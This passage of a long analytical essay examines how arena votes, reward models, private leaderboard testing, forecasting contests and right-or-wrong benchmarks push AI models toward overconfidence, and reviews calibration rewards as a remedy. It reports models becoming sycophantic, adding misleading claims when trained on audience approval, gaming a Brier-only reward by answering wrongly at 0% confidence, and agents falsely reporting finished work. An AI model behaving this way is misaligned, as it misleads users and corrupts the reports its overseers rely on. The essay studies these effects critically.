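The estimated effect of any one feature depended heavily on what else was in the calculation. When bold text was the only style feature, a difference of one standard deviation in its use raised the odds of winning by 27%. Adding the other kinds of formatting reduced that to 19%, and adding length and language reduced it to 11%. Long answers tend to contain more bold text and more lists, so an estimate for one feature alone includes some of the effect of the others. Likewise, part of the 0.10 for hedging could come from anything that tends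 to accompany it and is missing from Fradkin and colleagues' list, such as disclaimers or a reluctance to recommend anything.

The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten ranks or more. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, switching on style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found that the adjusted rankings were no closer than the raw ranking to the results of tests that involve no votes, although many readers would find the adjusted order more plausible. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The formatting adjustment slightly lowered the correlation with all seven outside tests, though none of those differences was statistically clear. The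 researchers could not match GPT-5.3 to the Epoch index, so the comparison does not show whether its jump was deserved.

Presentation may distract voters from quality, or it may be part of quality, because a model that understands a subject can organise its answer better. In that case, style control removes useful information. Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed, and they recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

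Controlling for hedging would raise the same problem. It would stop assistants from losing points for honest doubt, but it would equally protect an assistant that hedged every answer, however likely the answer was to be right. It would also remove any credit voters gave for well-placed doubt. Neither the raw nor the adjusted ranking would reward calibration, because neither measures how often a model's confident answers are right.

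Compar:IA suggests that voters rely on appearances mainly when they have little else to judge by. Using more bold text raised the odds of winning by 30% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 7% after a longer conversation. Nearly nine in ten votes came after a single exchange. People choose whether to continue, however, so the two groups of voters may have differed from the start.

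### Citations that don't support the claim

An answer can also overclaim without confident wording, by citing a source that does not support it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on assistants that search the web and cite what they find. Voters favored answers with more citations (a coefficient of 0.209 in the same kind of regression).

Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model read the cited pages for about 800 conversations and decide whether each page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported the claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Voters seem to have rewarded citations largely regardless of whether they were relevant. The sample is small for comparing two such close coefficients, and the result is a correlation, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other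 reasons. But if voters had been checking sources, irrelevant citations should not have helped.

Other voters have been more discerning about citations. In *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, voters clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list.

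These results are compatible if accuracy affects votes only when it is easy to check. A reader can spot a citation missing from the reference list without leaving the page, and someone who asks about a scientific field may already know its main papers. But a reader has to open and read a web page to find out that it doesn't support a claim. Sah and colleagues found the same pattern with advisers, whose accuracy mattered when feedback was free but not when there was none. A developer competing in a general arena can add a loosely related source with little effort, and doing so seems to win votes.

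### Private tests and selective publication

Developers can learn what voters like by entering several versions of a model and seeing which does best. Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million contests and found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test unreleased models anonymously, then publish only the version they chose. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, and found none from academic labs. Meta's total was 43 when they included Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images.

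Picking the highest score inflates a ranking even if all the variants are equally good. If a company tests 27 identical copies and chance typically moves each score about 10 points up or down, the best copy will score about 20 points above its true strength on average. Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

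LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap between them is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best result. LMArena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues' simulations put the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, and LMArena points out that these figures depend on the assumed spread of the simulated scores. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and adds that the gain shrinks toward zero as new votes arrive.

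Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena earns its money from evaluation services.

New votes after release correct for a variant that won by luck, but a variant that won because people like its manner will keep winning. The Decoder quotes Arena's operators as calling it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit people's preferences, but that depends on what people prefer. A company that tested a tentative variant against a plainer one would have a reason to release the plainer one, regardless of how well the evidence supported its answers.

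Private tests are poorly suited to that purpose, though. A variant that never hedged would score about 3 points higher than one that hedged at the average rate, and a typical chance error of 10 points would often hide that difference. Length and formatting have larger effects, so a company that chose the highest-scoring variant would mostly be selecting for those. Developers can exploit small preferences much more easily by training models on large numbers of votes.

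### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 5 April 2025, and it immediately ranked second on the leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they did not find it better than lower-ranked models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that the leaderboard had ranked a slightly different version, which Meta had "optimized for conversationality".

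Findeis and colleagues later compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts, using arena answers published by Chatbot Arena and new answers from the public model. The arena version's answers were longer in nearly every pair (a strength of +0.97) and had more bold and italic text (+0.96) and a more enthusiastic tone (+0.95). The score for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty was −0.03, so the judge either found the two versions similar in this respect or rarely found such acknowledgments in either.

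In this episode, a developer tailored a model closely to an arena's voters, mostly through the length, formatting and cheerfulness of its answers. This is weak evidence that arenas push developers to overclaim about facts. The clearer overclaim was about the product, because the ranking led people to expect a model they could not download.

### What Arena's rules now allow

Arena has since addressed some of these problems. It now reports the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold alongside its position, which makes it harder to advertise a two-point lead as a victory. Under its policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena treats the score of a model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the model's release. In early September, for instance, Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked eighth with a preliminary score.

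Developers who want a score shortly before a public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the tested model until it can test the public version. If this rule had been in force in 2025, Meta could not have kept Maverick's second place with a version it had not released.

Arena still lets companies test several variants privately, see the results and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of private variants at a time, such as three, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. The public therefore can't see how many versions a developer tried, or whether it passed over a more cautious one.

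Arena's *Product Changelog* records two further changes in 2026 that could have opposite effects on overclaiming. In July, Arena began offering rankings from reward models, which are programs trained to predict people's votes. These models will presumably reproduce voters' tastes, including any slight dislike of hedging, without a person reading the answers. In October, Arena introduced an Alignment Index for AI agents, which measures unauthorized actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". The last sounds close to the false reports of finished work that Smyth and colleagues found in agents' file reviews. If customers consult the index as well as the main ranking, an agent could lose business for a false report that its user never noticed.

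## What happens when models are trained on what wins

Training a model on votes changes how it writes, while
 choosing the highest-scoring variant only determines which existing model a company releases. With enough votes, a model can learn to exploit a voter preference too small for a private arena test to detect.

The usual method starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt. The developer then trains a second program, called a reward model, to give the preferred answer a higher score. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the loss that this training minimises for each pair:

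−log *σ*(*R*(preferred answer) − *R*(rejected answer))

*R* is the score and *σ* is the function that converts a logit into a probability, as in the arena formula. If people choose the more confident of two otherwise identical answers 52.5% of the time, a reward model that learns this preference exactly will score that answer 0.10 higher. The assistant then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers.

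This last step can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model. If training reached its optimum under the standard penalty, it would multiply the original odds of a confident wording by *e*^(score difference / penalty weight). The table applies this formula to an assistant that starts out equally likely to sound confident or tentative.

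| Weight of the penalty | Odds of a confident wording multiply by | Share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99% |
| No penalty | No limit | 100% |

A weight of 1 reproduces people's preferences, and smaller weights exaggerate them. Real training usually stops before the optimum, and a reward model may fail to capture a preference this small. Stronger preferences, such as the one for longer answers, would be easier to learn and would be exaggerated more. If people slightly preferred hedging, an assistant trained to the optimum would, by the same arithmetic, nearly always hedge.

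### Reward models that favour high confidence

Leng and colleagues tested reward models by attaching random confidence ratings to answers. In one test they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a rating from 7 to 10 and the other with a rating from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair. An assistant trained on these scores could therefore score higher just by raising its stated confidence.

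Before preference training, public models of the time gave a broad range of ratings on a set of common-sense questions. Afterwards, as one would expect, most of their ratings were near the top of the scale.

However, greater confidence need not worsen calibration, because preference training can also make answers more accurate. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Leng and colleagues compared this error before and after standard preference training on six sets of questions, each answered with and without written reasoning. Training lowered their Llama model's error in nine of the twelve comparisons. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, the error fell from 0.44 to 0.26 as accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. The figures suggest that the model became more confident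 in all twelve comparisons, but that its accuracy rose by more than its confidence in those nine. Their Mistral model's error changed little in most comparisons.

### Training on sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less truthful. Two models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing messages. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each picked the message they preferred.

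One training method taught the model to imitate the majority's choice, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, and they used GPT-4o to look for misleading claims before and after training. The table gives the results for sales pitches, from a test on 1,024 new products.

| Model and training method | Contests won against the original model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
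|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The Llama model trained only on choices increased sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the one that also learned from comments. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric.

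Qwen had the largest relative increase in misrepresentation, 57%, yet it gained almost no sales. The increase amounted to about five more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The paper's margins of error don't show whether it was, because they come from running the GPT-4o check three times, not from retraining the model.

The extra misrepresentation also cannot explain why Llama's pitches sold better. After training with comments, misrepresentation rose by 0.32 percentage points. Even if each additional misleading pitch had gone from a 50% chance of winning to a certain win, that would account for only 0.16 points of the 5.9-point gain. Llama must have gained mainly from changes that the check did not count as misrepresentation. Some of those may have been milder exaggeration. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training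 on choices, the pitch described "high-quality materials", and after training with comments, it specified silicone, which did not appear in the product description.

The other tasks gave mixed results. When the models were trained only on choices, disinformation in campaign statements rose from 5.7% to 7.0% in Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% in Llama. On social media, training with comments increased Qwen's disinformation from 1.7% to 4.8% but reduced Llama's from 7.8% to 5.5%, although both models' posts became more popular.

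El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, by 18% on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. Qwen now won nearly 58% of its sales contests after training with comments, while its misrepresentation rose only from 1.17% to 1.24%, so substantial gains in sales are possible with hardly any more deception.

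People also preferred pitches from the Llama trained with comments, choosing them over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This check covered only one model on one task. Participants said which pitch would make them more likely to buy, so the check measured the pitches' appeal, not what buyers would think after the product arrived.

### Whether agreeable models become miscalibrated

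False claims in a sales pitch are only indirect evidence about calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) measured calibration directly after training a Qwen3-8B model to agree with users who were wrong. The model earned 1 point for accepting a planted wrong answer and lost 1 for contradicting it. It could also earn up to 0.5 for confident wording and 0.2 for hedging.

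On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.103. A difference at least that large would appear by chance about 38% of the time, so this is not evidence of a collapse. Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, since before training it had corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts. Longer or stronger training might have a clearer effect.

The measurement could also have missed a change in how the model talks. Sahoo calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the four answer options, and did not ask it to state how sure it was. A model could learn to write "definitely" more often, which users would notice, while those probabilities stayed the same.

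Overconfidence can also increase when no person's preference is involved. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small model trained to search the web and rewarded for correct answers and the right format. On questions it got wrong both with and without search, its average confidence rose from 88% without search to 95% after training. For a model trained to run code, confidence in wrong answers to mathematics problems fell from 97% to 89%. Search results can make a wrong answer look well supported, whereas running code often exposes a mistake. A model's overconfidence may therefore come from the tools it was trained to use rather than from voters' preferences.

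### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 after relying too heavily on what users liked. It released the update in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

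OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not report an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

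Before the release, some expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the company's release tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave those results more weight and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. The company also said it would in future block a release over behavioural problems even when user tests looked good.

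This is good evidence that users' immediate approval can mislead a developer, but weak evidence about overclaiming. OpenAI did not publish calibration results for the two versions, and training for agreement did not clearly reduce calibration in Sahoo's experiment. A model can praise a bad business plan without stating any confidence in its success. But if it tells the user the plan will succeed when it has poor evidence for that, it is overclaiming as well as flattering.

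The correction may also have been unusually fast. Excessive praise was easy to notice in ordinary use, so OpenAI had enough complaints and other signals to act within days. Inflated confidence like assistant B's would be harder to notice.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the common practice of giving a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the common practice, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward.

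Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer and a confidence *q*, then subtracts the Brier score:

Reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². Assistant A's expected reward is 0.49 when it says 70%, and assistant B's is 0.4275 when it says 95%. Without the Brier term, both would be 0.70. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

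Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table compares the original model with versions trained on each reward. The last two columns are averages over six other sets of questions that the models were not trained on.

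| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated miscalibration on the kind of question used in training, with little change in accuracy. A model trained on mathematics problems improved similarly but by less, with a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 under the correctness reward. On unfamiliar questions, the error was still large, at 0.21, and the models sometimes stated high confidence in answers that contradicted each other.

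Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from instructing the model to analyse its uncertainty. Giving the correctness-only model those instructions reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis. Skipping the analysis also cut the average response from 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 113, close to the correctness-only model's 92, so a developer could get much of the improvement for a small increase in running costs.

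### When a calibration reward can be gamed

A larger Brier term does not always produce a better model. If a developer used the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The table compares the expected rewards for honest effort with the reward for this trick.

| Reward | Honest answer, 70% chance | Honest answer, 30% chance | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
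|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 0.28 | −0.12 | 0 |

With the doubled Brier term, the trick beats an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out the general conditions for avoiding this problem. Let a correct answer earn *f*(*q*) and a wrong one *g*(*q*). A model then has no reason to misreport its confidence or answer wrongly on purpose if

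*f*′(*q*)/(*q* − 1) = *g*′(*q*)/*q* ≤ 0

at every level of confidence and, as confidence approaches zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. (If the two ratios are strictly below zero, honest reporting is the only best choice.) With a Brier term of weight *k*, both ratios equal −2*k*, so the first condition holds. At zero confidence, a correct answer earns 1 − *k* and a wrong one earns 0, so the second holds only if *k* is 1 or less. RLCR uses exactly 1.

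When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions. The doubled term lowered accuracy on two of the four, compared with a reward for correctness alone. On a version of the questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy was 53% instead of 63% on easy questions and 10% instead of 21% on hard ones. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it was almost zero. The term with weight 1 left accuracy close to the correctness-only results.

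Some of this gaming resembles honest abstention. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence, which the researchers counted as wrong. A user might welcome "Unknown" on a question the model had little chance of answering. Among the difficult mathematics problems, however, the model gave up even on easier ones, which the correctness-only version solved 53% of the time.

Even at a weight of 1, with 0% confidence a correct answer earns the same as a wrong one. Xuan and colleagues suspected that this tie could make training unstable, so they designed a reward that gives a correct answer at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. Their search agents' calibration error fell by up to 68%, and accuracy remained competitive with that of agents trained only to be correct.

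Tan and colleagues also describe rewards that resist gaming but penalise slight overconfidence either less or more than slight underconfidence. Honest reporting still earns the most, but training is imperfect, and models trained with rewards more lenient toward overconfidence tended to end up more overconfident than models trained with the others. A company that wanted its assistant to sound sure could choose a reward more lenient toward overconfidence and still truthfully say that it had trained the assistant for calibration.

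### Whether calibration training would lose votes

None of these experiments tested a calibrated model in a live arena. Leng and colleagues came closest by running benchmarks on models trained with corrected reward models, which favoured high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. The corrected Llama model scored 8.05 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 8.00 after standard training. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions designed to match human preferences, it scored 14.1 compared with 14.6. Their Mistral model also did slightly better on the first test and slightly worse on the second. The correction therefore did little harm to general ability, but these tests were unlikely to prompt the models to state their confidence and don't show how voters would react if they did.

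In the arena votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, tentative hedging lowered an answer's score by about 17 Arena points, and the average model hedged that way in 18% of its answers. If calibration training raised that share to 40%, a rough estimate is that the model would lose about 4 more points. Raising the accuracy score of one answer in thirteen from 7 to 10 would offset the loss. The loss might be smaller if the model gave a percentage instead of saying "I'm not sure", because Gaertig and Simmons found that people tolerated numerical uncertainty in forecasts.

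A developer could also use a model's calibrated confidence to choose better answers without showing that confidence to users. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority vote. A developer who used this method but hid the confidence scores would win votes for accuracy and avoid any penalty for hedging, but users would not learn which answers to check.

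Companies can also undo part of the calibration by mixing rewards. If a developer adds an approval reward to RLCR that rises linearly by *s* as stated confidence goes from 0% to 100%, the model earns the most reward by stating its true chance of being right plus *s*/2, up to a maximum of 100%. With an *s* of 0.10, assistant A will say 75% instead of 70%. With an *s* of 0.50, it will say 95%, the same as assistant B, even though its developer still trains it with a proper scoring rule.

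## Contests and leaderboards that reward bold answers

Adding a Brier score to a model's reward encourages honest confidence because the model is rewarded for the score itself, whereas contests usually rank entrants by score and give a prize only to the winner. An entrant then has reason to maximize its chance of coming first, even if that slightly worsens its expected score.

### One prize for the best forecaster

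Suppose two forecasters both think an event is 70% likely, and the one with the lower Brier score wins the only prize. If both report 70%, they tie and toss a coin for it. If one reports 71%, she scores 0.0841 to her rival's 0.09 when the event happens, so she expects to win 70% of the time. The exaggeration worsens her expected score by only 0.0001.

Her rival can respond with 72%. Reporting slightly more than the other forecaster wins 70% of the time, and reporting less wins only 30%, so neither has a reason to stop before 100%. Once both report 100%, each again has a 50% chance of winning, and they are telling anyone who relies on their forecasts that the event is certain.

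The same thing can happen when forecasters are also paid for accuracy. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a model by Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) in which two forecasters are each paid a proper score, and the better one gets a bonus. They typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. In the 70% example, suppose each forecaster earns 1 minus her Brier score, plus the bonus if she wins. If both report 100% and the bonus is above 0.45, a bit less than half the pay for a perfect forecast, neither gains by lowering her forecast.

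Forecasters who disagree have a similar problem. In an example from Witkowski and colleagues, one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and the other 90%. If both report honestly, the more cautious one wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports more than 90%, she expects to win 80% of the time.

Boldness can be an even bigger advantage when there are many contestants. Suppose 100 assistants enter a contest and, for simplicity, all give the same answers, which are right 70% of the time. Ninety-nine, like assistant A, state 70% confidence every time. The last one chooses what confidence to state.

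| Confidence the last entrant states | Chance of winning over 10 questions | Chance of winning over 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1% | 1% |
| 75% | 38% | 30% |
| 95% (assistant B) | 15% | 0.2% |

An entrant that states 75% wins whenever more than 72.5% of the answers are right. Otherwise it comes last, which is no worse than coming second. Assistant B needs more than 82.5% of the answers to be right, which is fairly likely over ten questions and very unlikely over 100. A longer contest therefore deters gross exaggeration, but mild exaggeration still improves an entrant's chance of winning. Real entrants give different answers, so some honest ones would beat the exaggerator through luck or skill, which would shrink these advantages.

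In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won an annual contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning platform, in which entrants use statistical models to predict college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues quote him explaining that he modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then "searched for the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". He chose his probabilities to win, though this doesn't establish that they were too extreme.

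Contests give entrants an incentive to differ from each other, which need not mean guessing higher. If a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 and the closest guess wins, three forecasters who all say 50 each win a third of the time. If one of them switches to 49, that forecaster wins almost half the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that professional forecasters concerned with their reputation stay close to the expected answer, while winner-take-all contests push forecasts too far apart.

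Some of this distortion may be useful to a person who averages many forecasts, though not to someone who consults a single assistant. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others, in which a simple average was more accurate when the forecasts were strategic than when they were honest. Honest forecasters share the same public information, so a simple average of their forecasts gives it too much weight. Exaggeration gives more weight to what each forecaster knows privately. Better ways of combining forecasts can make the same correction with honest reports.

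### A lottery that makes honesty pay

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly the best policy if its rules fix the winner once the forecasts and outcomes are known. There are only so many possible winners but infinitely many possible forecasts, so a forecaster can often change her report without affecting who wins. Their remedy is to draw the winner by lottery and give better forecasts better odds. With *n* forecasters and one event, forecaster *i* wins with probability

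1/*n* + (1/*n*)(*R*ᵢ − the average *R* of the other forecasters)

Here *R* is a proper score between 0 and 1 on which higher is better, such as 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls depending on how they score relative to the rest. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she has the best chance of winning if she maximises her own expected score, which she does by reporting what she believes.

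Suppose assistants A and B enter this lottery with the same answer, which has a 70% chance of being right. If it is right, A has a 46% chance of winning the prize and B has 54%. If it is wrong, A has a 71% chance and B has 29%. Overall, A wins 53% of the time, whereas B would win 70% of the time if the prize always went to the better score.

Reporting honestly is each forecaster's best strategy here, whatever the other entrants report and however the forecaster feels about risk. The proof assumes that forecasters care only about winning and that they all submit their forecasts before any outcome is known. It also requires a score with fixed limits, which excludes the popular logarithmic score because that has no maximum penalty for a confident error. For several events, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances of winning across them and hold one lottery.

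The drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. With *n* forecasters, her chance of winning can't exceed 2/*n*, so in a field of 100 it is at most 2%, even if she is always right and everyone else is always certain of the wrong outcome. More realistically, if one of ten models has an average Brier score of 0.10 and the other nine have 0.20, the best model wins 11% of the time, barely more than the 10% it would get if the organiser picked the winner at random. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest in which honesty is the best strategy picks the better forecaster more often.

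With many events, a better version is to hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100%. This works only if the events are independent and forecasters treat them that way, so that learning about one event wouldn't change their forecasts for the others. The contest may also have to be very long. In the example with ten models, it takes about 6,800 questions before the best model's expected lead over any one rival is twice its standard error. A general knowledge test could include that many questions, but it would be hard to find thousands of unrelated events for a forecasting contest.

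A lottery also works better for awarding cash prizes than for establishing reputations. Customers want to know which assistant is most accurate, so a winner chosen partly at random is of little use to them. If the organiser also published the average scores, developers would compete for the top score, and the incentive to exaggerate would return.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most AI benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong, with no probability attached, so being bold means guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. On such an exam, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank.

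Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know the answers to 60 and would have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that admits when it doesn't know scores 60. On average, the model that always guesses scores 70 and ranks higher, although it gives 30 wrong answers and the other gives none.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −*L* and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) therefore makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*.

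| Confidence needed to answer (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for a 25% guess | Expected score for an answer with a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +0.25 | +0.70 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.50 | +0.40 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.00 | −0.20 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.50 | −2.00 |

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the model that always guesses would score −20 on the 100-question test, and the one that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing would still score 60.

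Some school exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, because the right threshold for answering depends on how serious an error would be, which a model can't determine on its own. They also want the best-known benchmarks to adopt penalties, because a model that does well on a separate test for hallucinations can still rank below others on the tests that customers look at. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, on which admitting ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

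In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy scores affect a developer's choices. They gave four models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, with and without a simple check in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with the check | Score with a penalty of 1, without the check | Score with a penalty of 1, with the check |
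|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% of the questions to 14%, but it also lowered its accuracy by 7 points. A developer competing on accuracy would have reason to omit it. When wrong answers carried a penalty of 1, every model did better with the check.

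The models in the table were not told about the penalty. Stating it raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so both models could withhold some of their bad guesses when given a reason to. Instructions to make its best guess had the opposite effect on Claude Opus 4.5, making it less cautious and raising its accuracy from 37% to 46%. Its usual caution had therefore lowered its score on an accuracy ranking by 9 points. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models still guessed too often without the check and scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

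A model that responds well to a stated penalty for errors may still guess in ordinary use, since users rarely say how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their three categories leave out the degrees of doubt real answers can express.

It is also hard to tell how much guessing the benchmarks cause. Kalai and most of his co-authors worked at OpenAI, which is free to train its models for something other than benchmark scores. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) argues for similar reforms but accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made their models better at abstaining without such reforms. He also cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models. Like the benchmarks, that training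 usually rewards right answers and gives nothing for abstaining.

Benchmarks for agents can have the same flaw. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that in AgentBench's database tasks, an agent that guesses a missing record number and happens to be right scores the same as one that checked first. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an agent that takes extra steps to check its work may run out of steps and get no credit. The paper also cites a finding that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Some tests instead reward doing nothing. On τ-bench, an agent that always returned an empty response scored 38%, more than GPT-4o.

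### Whether the leading models guess less

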